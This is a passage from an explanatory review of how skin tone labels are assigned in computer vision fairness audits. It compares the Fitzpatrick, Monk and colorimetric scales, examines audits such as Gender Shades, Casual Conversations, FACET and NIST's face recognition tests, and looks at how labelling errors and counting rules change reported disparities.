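# Skin tone labels in audits of computer vision: how raters assign them and how their errors affect the results

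## Skin tone, the scales used to label it, and the audits that need it

A skin tone label records how light or dark a person's skin is, usually as a number on a colour scale. Researchers add these labels to photographs to test computer vision systems, which find faces, recognise people, classify pictures or generate new ones. Several of these systems have made more mistakes on people with darker skin. To check another system for this problem, auditors need test images and the skin tone of everyone in them. Photographs rarely come with that information, so auditors mostly ask people, known as raters, to look at each face and pick the closest shade. How raters choose, how much they agree and how their mistakes affect the test are empirical questions, and the answers depend on what counts as the right label.

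### An audit in miniature

Suppose an auditor runs a face detector over 1,000 photographs, each showing one face. Raters have placed 800 of the people in a lighter-skinned group and 200 in a darker-skinned group. The detector misses 16 faces in the lighter group and 20 in the darker one. Its overall error rate is 36/1,000, or 3.6%, which is low enough for a vendor to advertise. But the rate is 16/800, or 2%, for the lighter group and 20/200, or 10%, for the darker group. The gap is 8 percentage points, a fivefold difference.

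Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, named this procedure disaggregated evaluation, which means assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. In their example, a test set holds 90 items from group A and 10 from group B, and the system gets every A right and every B wrong. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy for group B is zero. An overall rate is an average weighted by group size, so even complete failure on a small group changes it little.

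Both groups' error rates depend on the skin tone labels. If the detector misses a dark-skinned man and a rater places him in the lighter group, his photograph and the failure are counted in that group instead of the darker one. This changes both error rates, even though the detector's output is the same.

Finding a gap does not establish its cause. Barocas and colleagues point out that poor lighting hurts face detection more for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people, so an auditor who uses only well-lit portraits will miss a disparity that appears in dim rooms. If the photographs of darker-skinned people are the badly lit ones, part of the gap is due to the lighting. For reasons like these, Barocas and colleagues regard most of the famous evaluations as exploratory, meaning that they are good for turning up likely disparities but were not designed to prove them. They also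 avoid the word "audit", which in other industries means an official examination with agreed roles and duties. Writers on skin tone tend to use the word more loosely, for the evaluation itself.

### From race to skin tone

Many studies group faces by race. In *Gender Shades*, an audit of three commercial gender classifiers, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) grouped them by skin type instead. They reasoned that people in the same racial category can look very different, so a benchmark whose Black faces are all lighter-skinned would not show how a classifier performs on darker-skinned Black people. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time within a country. Skin tone also matters for a physical reason. Manufacturers calibrate default camera settings to expose lighter skin well, so darker faces are more likely to be badly exposed, which makes them harder for software to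 analyze.

In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) extend the criticism of categories to the datasets that vision researchers depend on. They argue that researchers measure both fairness and diversity by counting race labels, but the categories behind those labels are ill-defined and unstable. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of image generators, gives the same reasons for preferring skin tone to race.

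In *Skin Tone and Medical Devices*, a talk to the US Food and Drug Administration, the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk argues that census race and skin tone are different characteristics, and that skin tone has inequalities of its own. His slides put the gap in schooling between Black and white Americans aged 25 to 44 at 10.2 months, and the gap between light-skinned and dark-skinned respondents to the National Survey of American Life, most of whom are Black, at 15.4 months. In another talk, *Skin Tone, Colorism, and the Limits of Census Categories*, Monk traces the confusion of race and skin tone to the habit of using "colour" to mean membership of a stigmatised racial category, as Martin Luther King Jr. did when he hoped that his children would not be judged by the colour of their skin.

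Grouping by tone lets auditors record an observable property instead of deciding anyone's race, but they can then conclude little about race. Barocas and colleagues note that some of the most disadvantaged groups in a society are racial ones. *FACET* (2023), a fairness benchmark from researchers at Meta, explicitly warns against using perceived skin tone as a proxy for race or ethnicity. The sociologists Junia Howell and Michael Emerson compared five ways to classify Americans. According to the sociology magazine Contexts, a skin colour rating that disregarded lineage was the worst at capturing racial inequality in income, education and self-rated health, and a scheme of five racial categories was the best. This is compatible with Monk's schooling figures, because tone can separate people strongly within one racial category and still sort a whole population poorly. A light-skinned Asian American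 and a white American, for example, may have the same skin tone but different social positions.

Similarly, if software that analyzes faces fails on an eye shape or hairstyle common in one population, grouping people by skin tone will make the failure harder to see. In *Skin Deep*, a review of how vision researchers label skin tone, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) found that many papers nevertheless treat tone and race as the same thing.

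### Who or what supplies the label

*Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023), a study from Google, lists four sources of labels about people in images: the person in the picture, a third-party rater, a computation on the pixels, and the image caption. Captions rarely mention skin, so researchers who need skin tone labels have to use one of the other three.

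Asking people to label their own skin tone respects what they know about themselves, but existing datasets rarely offer a way to contact the people pictured. Collecting new images from willing participants is expensive and tends to produce tidy, posed pictures unlike those a deployed system processes. Researchers do not always ask even when participants are available. In Casual Conversations, a video dataset from Meta, participants stated their own age and gender, but raters labeled their skin tone.

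A rater needs only the image to label skin tone. Some studies have used dermatologists, who are few and expensive, but the usual choice is crowdworkers, who can label a large dataset.

Computing skin tone from an image's pixels is cheaper than using human raters, but pixel values depend on the colour and strength of the light as well as the colour of the skin. Software also has to find a face before it can sample the skin. If it misses darker faces more often, the people it misses get no label and drop out of the audit that should have detected the failure. A classifier trained to assign the labels still depends on human raters, because it learns from labels they supplied.

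None of these methods involves contact with the skin. A calibrated instrument held against the face gives far more consistent readings, but the person must be present, so auditors working with photographs from the web can't use one.

### Perceived tone and measured tone

Whether a label is correct depends on what it is meant to match. Measured skin tone is the colour that a calibrated instrument reads from the skin, while perceived skin tone is the tone that observers judge a person to have. The two can differ greatly. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), which introduces a large dataset of labelled faces, describes a person whose skin is a 10, the darkest step of a ten-step scale, but looks like a 3 under intense light. If the label is meant to match measured skin tone, it should be 10. A rater who reports what the photograph shows has some grounds for choosing 3, and one who mentally corrects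 for the glare, as people routinely do without noticing, will choose a higher number.

Schumann and colleagues at Google found a related ambiguity in a pilot study. Photographers judged the skin visible in the picture and corrected for the shooting conditions. Dermatologists were more inclined to estimate the tone of the skin under the clothes, an approach that makes sense in a clinic. The team wanted labels that reflect social perception, so it recruited photographers.

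They base their preference for perceived tone on how people treat one another. They cite research that links perceived tone to job applications, wages, schooling and health, so an auditor concerned about such treatment should record an observer's impression. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), from a biometrics laboratory and the US Department of Homeland Security, argue in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* that anyone who wants to improve a camera or a pulse oximeter, the clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, needs to know the optical properties of the skin itself. Monk recommends collecting both kinds of data, because a device may fail some patients for optical reasons and others for social ones.

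I see no general answer in these arguments for audits of vision systems, and there probably is none, because a camera responds to light, while a failure harms a person whom others see as dark or light.

How to read a study of raters depends on what it scored them against, because raters can agree well with an expert's perception of skin tone and poorly with an instrument's measurement, or the reverse. Schumann and colleagues used the expert's perception, in the form of labels that Monk himself had assigned, while Cook and colleagues used instrument measurements.

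### Colour as three numbers

Researchers who measure skin colour usually report it in CIELAB, which describes a colour with three values. L* is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white). The other two are a*, which runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b*, which runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Skin is reddish and yellowish, so its a* and b* are normally positive.

Since a* and b* are hard to picture, Cook and colleagues convert them into hue and chromaticity:

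$$\text{hue} = \frac{180}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{b^*}{a^*}\right) \qquad \text{chromaticity} = \sqrt{a^{*2} + b^{*2}}$$

Hue is an angle. A low angle means pinker skin and a high one yellower skin. Chromaticity is the strength of the colour, its distance from grey. The mismatch between two colours, written ΔE, is the straight-line distance between them:

$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(L_1^*-L_2^*)^2 + (a_1^*-a_2^*)^2 + (b_1^*-b_2^*)^2}$$

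Two people with the same lightness fall on the same step of a scale that runs only from light to dark, even if one looks pinker and the other yellower. For example, both might have L* = 55, but one has a* = 16 and b* = 12, and the other has a* = 12 and b* = 16. Both have a chromaticity of 20, but their hues are about 37 and 53 degrees, and ΔE between them is about 5.7. Among the volunteers Cook and colleagues measured, L* ranged from about 30 to 70 and hue from about 20 to 65 degrees.

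Most audits record only how light or dark skin is and ignore the rest of its color. Thong and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, added the hue angle and found biases in vision datasets and models that a light-to-dark scale had not revealed. Sociology research has a similar gap. Branigan, Nunez and colleagues (2023), in *Variation in Skin Red and Yellow Undertone*, observe that the link between lightness and social outcomes is well established, but little is known about undertones. Some recent audits don't use a scale. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) uses continuous values of lightness and hue from the visible skin in each image. Another measure, the individual typology angle, combines lightness (L*) with the yellow-blue value (b*) and ignores the red-green value (a*).

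### The Fitzpatrick scale

For years, the standard skin tone scale in computer vision research was the Fitzpatrick scale. Thomas Fitzpatrick, a dermatologist at Harvard Medical School, devised it in 1975 to help doctors decide how much ultraviolet A to give psoriasis patients who had first taken the drug methoxsalen. Doctors had given some patients too much when they judged the dose by hair and eye colour, so Fitzpatrick asked people how their skin reacted to the sun instead. The scale began with four types, and types V and VI were added later to include people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. Monk's slides to the Food and Drug Administration show the six types roughly as follows.

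| Type | Reaction to sunlight | Colour description |
|---|---|---|
| I | Always burns, never tans | Pale white |
| II | Usually burns, tans with difficulty | Fair white |
| III | Burns mildly, tans gradually | White to olive |
| IV | Rarely burns, tans with ease | Moderate brown |
| V | Very rarely burns, tans very easily | Dark brown |
| VI | Never burns, tans very easily | Very dark brown to black |

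Fitzpatrick asked about burning and tanning because appearance had proved a poor guide to them, but vision researchers later used his scale to measure appearance. John Howard and colleagues at the Maryland Test Facility, a biometrics testing site, objected to this in a 2020 presentation that Monk's slides reproduce. They argued that a Fitzpatrick type comes from a patient's own report or a doctor's examination, whereas every vision study that had applied the scale relied on raters looking at pictures. A photograph does not show whether somebody burns, so the Fitzpatrick types in those studies were in effect six steps of skin colour.

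The six Fitzpatrick types represent the range of skin colour poorly. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that three of them can apply to people perceived as White, which leaves three for most of the world. Monk cites a 2010 study by Pichon and colleagues in which the scale overestimated how many Black people have type IV skin. Monk also thinks the scale's usual palette covers only a narrow middle range, and may be too dark for many light-skinned people and not dark enough for many dark-skinned ones. Thong and colleagues say that the definitions are too loose for raters to apply consistently, and that up to half of dermatologists use the types to describe race or ethnicity. Some medical studies also find that the scale predicts sunburn, its original purpose, poorly, especially in ethnic minorities.

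Buolamwini and Gebru knew that the Fitzpatrick scale was skewed towards lighter skin and called its categories fairly coarse, but they chose it because dermatologists used it and it gave auditors a scientific starting point. That was a reasonable defence in 2018, when the alternative was often no skin tone label. Later researchers defended the scale less convincingly, on the grounds that it was simple and widely used.

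### The Monk scale

Google released the Monk scale in May 2022. It has ten shades, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). BusinessWorld's *Google unveils new 10-shade skin tone scale to test AI for bias* reported that it was meant to replace a standard that had become popular across the industry for testing facial recognition and heart-rate sensors.

The scale was first made to let survey researchers record skin colour in diverse populations easily, reliably and at low cost, although *FACET* describes it as made specifically for computer vision. Monk devised it in 2019, according to *Ellis Monk's research highlighted in The Harvard Gazette* (Harvard Department of Sociology, 2026). The Harvard Gazette (2022) reports that Google's responsible AI team learned of the scale after approaching Monk, when they discussed finding an alternative to Fitzpatrick. The National Social Life, Health, and Aging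 Project, a national survey of older Americans, adopted it in 2021.

Using ten shades is a compromise. Makeup brands sell foundation in 40 shades or more, but Google's *A closer look at the research* says that rating photographs reliably on a 40-point scale is almost impossible. Schumann and colleagues similarly worry that raters may be unable to tell neighbouring shades apart on an older 36-shade chart.

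Each shade comes as an orb and a swatch. The orb is a small shaded sphere with several tones, which resembles skin more closely than a flat patch does, and raters are meant to use it. The swatch is a flat rectangle in the orb's most prominent colour, for researchers who need an exact value. There is also a printed card for use in person. The user punches a hole in each shade, holds the card over the skin and slides it along to find the shade that best matches the skin showing through its hole. This works only if the printer reproduces the colours accurately.

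It is less clear how Monk arrived at the ten colours. His slides list his sources as fieldwork in the United States and Brazil, software that generates faces for psychology experiments, and world maps of ultraviolet exposure and skin tone. They also mention interviews and national surveys that tested the result. But Cook and colleagues state that the method behind the palette is not publicly known. Without it, outsiders cannot recompute the shades from the same data. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026), a computer graphics paper, adds that the reference colours come from uncalibrated lighting.

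The colour codes on the slides, converted to CIELAB as a rough check, give L* values of about 94, 92, 93, 87, 78, 55, 43, 31, 21 and 15. The steps are very uneven. Shades 2 and 3 differ by less than one unit, and shade 3 is slightly lighter although it is nominally darker, while shades 5 and 6 differ by 23 units. The five lightest swatches are lighter than any skin in Cook and colleagues' sample, where measured L* ranged from roughly 30 to 70, and the two darkest are darker. This need not be a defect in a palette for perceived tone, since a face can look much paler or darker in a photograph than the skin does under an instrument. But auditors cannot treat Monk numbers as measurements or assume that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 5 to 6.

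Google anticipated part of this criticism. It acknowledges that evenly spaced colour values would have been the simplest choice, but says they would have ignored how colourism, discrimination against people with darker skin, has affected different communities. Cook and colleagues instead built a rival, the Colorimetric scale, from instrument readings of people's faces. The Monk scale remains more common in recent vision research.

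### Which scale people find inclusive

Part of the case for the Monk scale comes from a survey by Heldreth, Monk and colleagues (2024), *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?* They asked 2,214 people in the United States about the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, the ten-point Monk scale, and the 40 shades of the cosmetics brand Fenty Beauty. Respondents found the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than either of the others, and this was especially true of people with darker skin, people of colour in general, and women. There was no statistically meaningful difference between the Monk and Fenty palettes in how well people felt represented.

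The authors include the scale's inventor and several Google employees, so they were hardly neutral. That matters little for their result on the Fitzpatrick scale, which agrees with what critics with no stake in a successor had already found. The tie with Fenty deserves more caution, because failing to detect a difference does not establish that the palettes are equal. It does suggest that cutting 40 shades to ten reduces perceived inclusion less than one might fear. The survey cannot establish whether people in Brazil, India or Ghana would answer as Americans did.

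Feeling represented by a scale is different from finding an accurate match on it. Monk has said that he was aiming for representation: "It's about giving people something they can see themselves in." Cook and colleagues asked volunteers whether the Monk or the Colorimetric palette better matched their own skin. Every racial group preferred the Colorimetric palette on a grey background, but on a white one Asian, Hispanic and White volunteers switched to the Monk palette, while Black volunteers still preferred the Colorimetric. Volunteers with lighter skin were more likely to favour the Monk palette, even though its lighter shades differed most from the skin of the people who chose them.

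## Audits of face analysis and image classification

### Gender Shades

In 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru set out to test gender classifiers by skin type, but existing benchmarks had too few darker-skinned people. One of the two researchers assigned a Fitzpatrick type to one photograph of each person in IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, and in Adience, a larger benchmark for gender classification. Lighter-skinned people made up 86.2% of Adience and 79.6% of IJB-A, which had only 22 darker-skinned women.

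Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own dataset from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose politicians because their identities are public and governments post their photographs under permissive licences. To get enough women, they started from an international ranking of parliaments by share of female members. They chose Rwanda, which ranked first, and the next two African countries on the list, Senegal and South Africa, for darker skin. The Nordic countries were also near the top, so they added Iceland, Finland and Sweden for lighter skin.

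Three raters, including the two authors, assigned each face a gender and a Fitzpatrick skin type. A surgical dermatologist provided the definitive skin type. Each final skin type label is therefore one expert's judgement of one photograph. The paper does not report how often the raters and the dermatologist disagreed.

For the audit's main results, Buolamwini and Gebru merged the six types into two groups, "lighter" (types I to III, 681 people) and "darker" (types IV to VI, 589 people). They did this because a label estimated from a photograph, without an instrument or Fitzpatrick's questionnaire, could easily be off by one type. Merging keeps some of these errors from affecting the results, since a II mistaken for a III stays in the lighter group, but a III mistaken for a IV still moves to the darker group. They also chose countries whose populations were at opposite ends of the scale, hoping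 to have few faces near the border between the groups.

Because of that precaution, continent and skin group coincide for 91% of the faces. About 570 of the 589 darker-skinned people sat in African parliaments, and about 590 of the 681 lighter-skinned people sat in European ones. Any other difference between the African and European portraits, such as sharpness or pose, could therefore be mistaken for an effect of skin type.

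Buolamwini and Gebru sent the portraits to commercial classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the percentage of faces in each group whose gender the classifier got wrong. The last column comes from an August 2018 repeat of the audit.

| Vendor | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
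| Face++ | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 17.0 |

Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the people in the test but accounted for 61% to 72% of each classifier's mistakes. Breaking down the results by skin type alone would have hidden part of this. Face++ was wrong on 16.5% of darker faces and 4.7% of lighter ones, but the gap came from its errors on women, since it classified darker-skinned men slightly better than lighter-skinned men.

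"Gender Shades" analyzed South Africa separately to test whether the quality of the photographs explained the gap. South Africa's parliament had the widest range of skin types, with 346 darker and 91 lighter faces, and the most consistent lighting and pose. Error rates for darker-skinned women there were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. None of the three misclassified a lighter-skinned woman, but there were only about 27 of them, so the true error rate for that group could be up to about 10%. The gap is still much too large to be due to chance, and differences between countries' photographs cannot explain it.

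Skin colour itself may not have caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru allowed that darker skin might go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the classifiers' training data. Later that year, researchers tested this idea in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) by changing the skin type of a face in a photograph while keeping every other feature fixed. The change had a minimal effect on the classification, and they concluded that the unequal accuracy probably came from other features correlated with skin type. Recolouring a photograph does not reproduce what a camera does to dark skin in poor light, so skin colour could still affect accuracy through exposure. But the result fits the table well, because if dark skin alone caused the errors, Face++ should have misclassified darker-skinned men much more often than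 it did.

The labels were still useful, because an auditor who sorts faces by skin type and finds a twentyfold difference in error rates has identified people whom the product serves badly, whatever the reason.

### The repeat audit

All three vendors released new versions within about seven months of receiving the results. The repeat audit used the same portraits and skin type labels, so the fall in error could be attributed to the classifiers rather than to a change in labelling. The gap in error rate between the best and worst groups fell from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Two companies not in the first audit did about as badly as the original three had. Amazon's classifier was wrong on 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's on 22.5%, and neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

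How far these numbers can be trusted depends partly on which faces and answers were counted. The repeat audit left out any face that a system failed to detect, so a classifier was not penalized for failing to find a dark face. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the auditors found 17.0%. The company had tested a replica of the benchmark and counted only the answers in which its classifier was more than 99% confident. The different counting rule thus changed the error rate by more than 13 points without any change to the skin tone labels.

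The vendors did not have the portraits in the meantime, but the paper had explained how to assemble them, so a company could have tuned its product to similar faces. The results are also for products from 2017 and 2018. IBM left the face recognition market in 2020, and its error rates do not describe current software.

### Test sets with more raters

The portraits were few, posed and well lit, and one dermatologist decided the final label for each. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) introduced Casual Conversations, a larger dataset from Meta. It has 45,186 videos of 3,011 paid participants, filmed in five cities in the southern and eastern United States, some of them in dim light. Eight raters gave each participant a Fitzpatrick type after seeing frames from several videos, which makes a label less dependent on the light in any one shot.

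Each rater could mark an answer as uncertain, which made it count as half a vote. The type with the most votes became the label. Suppose three raters are sure of type IV, while five choose type V but are unsure. Type IV gets 3 votes and type V gets 2.5, so the dataset records type IV although most raters chose V. This may well be the better answer, since confident raters may know more. But an auditor who has only the final label cannot tell a unanimous vote from a near tie, and so cannot set the doubtful cases aside.

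Hazirbas and colleagues kept the six types separate in the dataset so that users could group them as they liked. They themselves preferred three pairs (I and II, III and IV, V and VI), each with roughly a third of the participants.

They then tested three gender classifiers and reported a drastic drop in precision on types V and VI. For LightFace, the most accurate of the three, precision was between 56% and 62% on types I to IV and about 42% on the two darkest. These figures, which seem to strongly confirm the 2018 audit, are inconsistent with the overall precision of 44% given in the paper. If precision is around 61% for two thirds of the participants and around 42% for the other third, overall precision should be near 55%.

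The lower score for skin types V and VI is probably due to how precision was averaged. About three participants gave their gender as "Other", which a classifier with two categories can never return. If precision was averaged over the genders present in each group, a single such participant adds a zero to the average and lowers the group's score by a third, for example from 62% to 41%. The age groups show the same jump, with LightFace scoring 60% on people over 45 and about 45% on both younger groups, and facial differences don't obviously explain it. Removing the suspected penalty raises types V and VI to about 63%, level with the rest. Most of the reported gap would then be due to how the "Other" responses were handled, and hardly any of it to skin.

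Their test of deepfake detectors, programs that judge whether a video is fake, doesn't have this problem. They scored the five best entries in a public competition on 4,945 videos by log-loss, which is lower for better predictions and penalizes confident wrong answers most. The winner's loss was 0.147 on type I and 0.265 on type VI. Four of the five detectors did worst on type VI, though one of them did almost as badly on type III, and the fifth did worst on type III. Dim light probably doesn't explain the winner's result, since its loss was slightly lower on dark videos than on bright ones.

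Other auditors soon used the same labels. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) measured how often commercial face detectors failed on deliberately degraded images. It returned to the two-way split, with types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The error was 8.5% for lighter-skinned participants and 9.7% for darker-skinned participants. A small gap is unsurprising because detecting a face is easier than classifying its gender. The gap was larger among younger men, for whom the error rate was 35% higher for darker skin. Among women aged 45 to 64, the error rate was not significantly higher for darker skin. Dimly lit rooms raised the error for both skin groups.

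Meta released a second version of Casual Conversations in 2023, with about 5,600 people and 26,000 videos, in which raters used the Monk scale as well as Fitzpatrick. Researchers still use both versions. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) uses them to test four language models that accept images, sound and video, on tasks that include estimating a person's age or gender and recognising what the person is doing. Audits of newer systems therefore still rely on judgements that a small group of raters made years earlier.

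### Keeping the disagreement

*FACET*, Meta's other benchmark of 2023, covers 50,000 people in 32,000 ordinary photographs. It tests whether software can find a person, outline them, or recognise them as belonging to one of 52 categories, such as nurse, guitarist or skateboarder. Of the benchmarks covered here, it departs furthest from giving each person a single definitive skin tone label.

Meta recruited raters in the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan, because a rater's own skin tone can affect how they perceive other people's. To qualify, candidates had to match enough of the reference answers on a practice set. Three raters then judged each person on the Monk scale. Each rater had to select at least two neighbouring shades, and the dataset records how many times raters chose each shade. For example, one person's entry might be "shade 4 once, shade 5 three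 times, shade 6 twice". An auditor can turn these counts into a single number or use them to leave out people on whom the raters disagreed.

Raters could also decline to answer rather than guess, and the dataset marks skin tone as "unknown" for 37% of the people in it. If raters decline more often for people in shadow or far from the camera, the audit loses some of the photographs on which software is most likely to fail.

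The main result by skin tone is for a standard detector that draws a box around each person. Recall is the share of people the detector finds, and a person counts as found only if the detector's box overlaps the correct box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. When the required overlap was 0.75, recall was 85.0% for the lightest shade and 80.4% for the darkest. When it was 0.5, recall was 98.4% for the lightest and 96.5% for the darkest. The detector found nearly everyone at the looser requirement, so most of the gap at 0.75 came from how closely its boxes fit.

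The groups behind these ten figures overlap. Someone whom raters marked 4, 5 and 6 is counted under all three shades, so the shares for the ten shades add up to 272% of the people in the dataset. Neighbouring shades have many people in common, which tends to make their recall similar and the decline from shade to shade look smooth. Comparing the two ends of the scale is more informative because they share few if any people, but that comparison depends on only about a thousand people at shade 10, against 27,000 at shade 4.

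The gap also varied with hair. The researchers compared people with the three lightest and three darkest shades, again with an overlap of 0.75. Recall was 87.8% for lighter skin and 77.5% for darker skin among bald people, and 87.3% and 80.9% among people with coily hair. Among people with straight hair, recall was slightly higher for darker skin, at 85.6% against 84.8%. As with the gender classifiers, darker skin did not reduce performance by a fixed amount.

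An audit can only group errors by skin tone when they involve a person. If a detector mistakes a coat stand for a person, there is no skin tone to record. *FACET* therefore uses recall, which measures missed people but not false alarms. In image classification, biases in opposite directions can cancel out in overall accuracy, so *FACET* compares groups within each type of person, and only when both groups have at least 50 examples. About a thousand people at shade 10 are spread over 52 types, an average of around 20 per type, so for many types the benchmark cannot be used to tell whether a classifier recognises the darkest-skinned people less often.

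Sony AI published the FHIBE benchmark in November 2025. It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, who gave consent, were paid and described many of their own characteristics. Self-description removes the need to combine votes from several raters, but it gives only one answer per person, so an auditor can't use disagreement to tell which answers may be unreliable.

### What the official face recognition tests measure

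Gender classifiers and person detectors analyze a single image, while face recognition compares two images to determine whether they show the same person. It can reject a true match (a false negative) or match two different people (a false positive). A false negative may leave a traveller stuck at a gate, while a false positive may let an impostor through or, in a police search, put an innocent person on a list of candidates.

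The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the tests that vendors and journalists cite most. Its 2019 study covered 189 algorithms and, according to NIST, used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from the operational databases of the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. Depending on the algorithm, false positives were 10 to 100 times as frequent for Asian and African American faces as for Caucasian ones.

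NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) used photographs of people without skin tone labels. The police photographs came with a record of race, while the other collections had only the person's country of birth. For the other collections, NIST limited its analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where country of birth might reasonably stand in for race.

The current tests work in the same way. NIST, which publishes the results on its page *FRTE Demographics*, groups people by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. To measure false positives, it compares good portraits of different people who share all three characteristics, with each algorithm set to accept 3 in 100,000 such pairs overall. It reports, for example, how many times higher the false positive rate is for people born in East Africa than for people born in Eastern Europe.

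Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported that by the autumn of 2026 the ranking of algorithms in the latest one-to-one tests had changed but demographic disparities remained. The measured size of these disparities depends partly on how they are calculated. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, described research by the testing company Fime and academic partners which found that no single fairness metric can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition systems.

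Fairness metrics can disagree about which of two algorithms is less fair. In an invented example, two algorithms each average 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons across five regions. The first has regional rates of 1, 3, 3, 3 and 5, and the second has 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7. Dividing the worst rate by the best gives 5 for the first algorithm and 3.5 for the second, so the first looks less fair. Dividing the worst rate by the average gives about 1.7 and 2.3, so the second looks less fair. NIST publishes both ratios, along with several others.

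A gap between regions of birth is weak evidence about skin colour, whichever metric is used. East Africans and Eastern Europeans differ on average in skin tone, but also in face shape and in how often they appear in training data. The 2019 false positive rates were high for Asian faces even though many people in that group have light skin, so a high rate does not necessarily reflect dark skin. Region of birth, like race, is also only a rough guide to a person's skin tone.

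Skin colour probably matters more for false negatives than for false positives. NIST attributes false positives mainly to anatomical similarity between faces and finds them even in pristine images. They can arise when an algorithm was trained on too few people from one population and gives pairs of them higher similarity scores. False negatives depend heavily on the photograph, and NIST gives the example of a camera that underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin. Skin tone labels would therefore be most useful for studying false negatives, which NIST reports by region of birth, using airport photographs of middling quality. The NIST tests establish that face recognition fails more often on people from some parts of the world, which is reason enough for concern, but they do not prove that it fails on dark skin.

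### How researchers document their labels

The benchmarks above are well known and comparatively well described. To study ordinary practice, Barrett and colleagues searched the main computer vision and computing venues for papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Keyword searches returned 157 papers. Many of these called for more diverse skin tones, or acknowledged that systems do worse on dark skin, but did not label skin tone. Excluding them and others that did not fit left 50 papers for the review.

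Only nine papers described how they assigned the labels, reported how many people had each tone, and analysed how uncertain or inconsistent the labels were. Eight of the nine used human raters, usually several per image. The labour kept most of their datasets small, with an average of 7,789 images excluding the two largest. Some of the nine still ended up with only two groups, lighter and darker.

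The other 41 lacked at least one of the three elements. Ten did not describe the labelling process, eight did not name the scale, and seven did not make clear who did the labelling. At least 34 appear to have lacked an analysis of uncertainty, but the review is inconsistent on the number. It gives 34 in one place and states in another that none of the 41 reported such an analysis.

The review calls these 41 papers "ambiguous", but they vary widely in how much they report. The papers by Buolamwini and Gebru and by Hazirbas and colleagues are both on the list. Both named their scale, said who chose the labels and gave the distribution of skin types, but neither reported a measure of agreement. At the other extreme, authors assigned the tones themselves, using their own categories such as "fair" and "medium", and gave little or no account of how they chose between them. Everyone in one dataset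 turned out to have the same Fitzpatrick type, and its creators left it that way. Sorting the papers was also a matter of judgement, and a single author carried out the review.

Four papers used racial terms as skin tone categories. One had a category called "Asian-skin", and another sorted people into "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks". A third used "Black", "South Asian", "Northern Asian" and "White", assuming that people from the same region have similar skin. An audit that uses such labels reports differences between races as differences between skin tones, and a reader who sees only the results cannot tell that the categories were racial.

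## Audits of image generators

An image generator makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Auditors request many pictures and record who appears in them. They cannot count errors, as they do for a face detector, because a prompt such as "a doctor" has no single right answer. The skin tone labels are therefore the result of the audit, whereas in an audit of a detector they only sort people into groups. If raters judge every face one shade too light, a detector's gap in error rates between groups may hardly change, but the results for a generator will be one shade too light.

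### The skin tone of a person who does not exist

Raters can label only the apparent skin tone of a generated person, because there is no real skin to measure with an instrument. If a face looks dark in a dim room, they cannot check whether the image shows a dark-skinned person or a lighter-skinned person in shadow.

That leaves perceived tone as the natural standard, which suits these audits because a generator influences people through what they see. Pixel colour differs slightly from perceived tone. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025), by Kyra Wilson, Sourojit Ghosh and Aylin Caliskan, uses a colour metric based on human vision to approximate what viewers experience. Such metrics track how different two patches of colour look, but an average of pixels doesn't allow for the lighting, as people do when they look at a face.

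*Beyond Fitzpatrick*, a 2025 dermatology paper, reports that an algorithm assigned Monk shades to generated clinical images with 84% to 89% accuracy. For a generated face, accuracy can only mean agreement with another label for the same picture or with the tone requested in the prompt. Balanced accuracy, which gives rare shades as much weight as common ones, was only 58% for generated faces, so the algorithm must have done much worse on some shades than on others.

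### Prompts, samples and labels

An auditor first chooses the prompts. Neutral prompts, such as "a person", show whom the generator depicts by default, while others name an occupation, a place or a social group. The same prompt gives a different picture each time, so the auditor has to repeat it. If 5% of a generator's pictures show dark-skinned people, their share will usually be between 1% and 9% in a sample of 100 pictures, and between 3% and 7% in a sample of 400.

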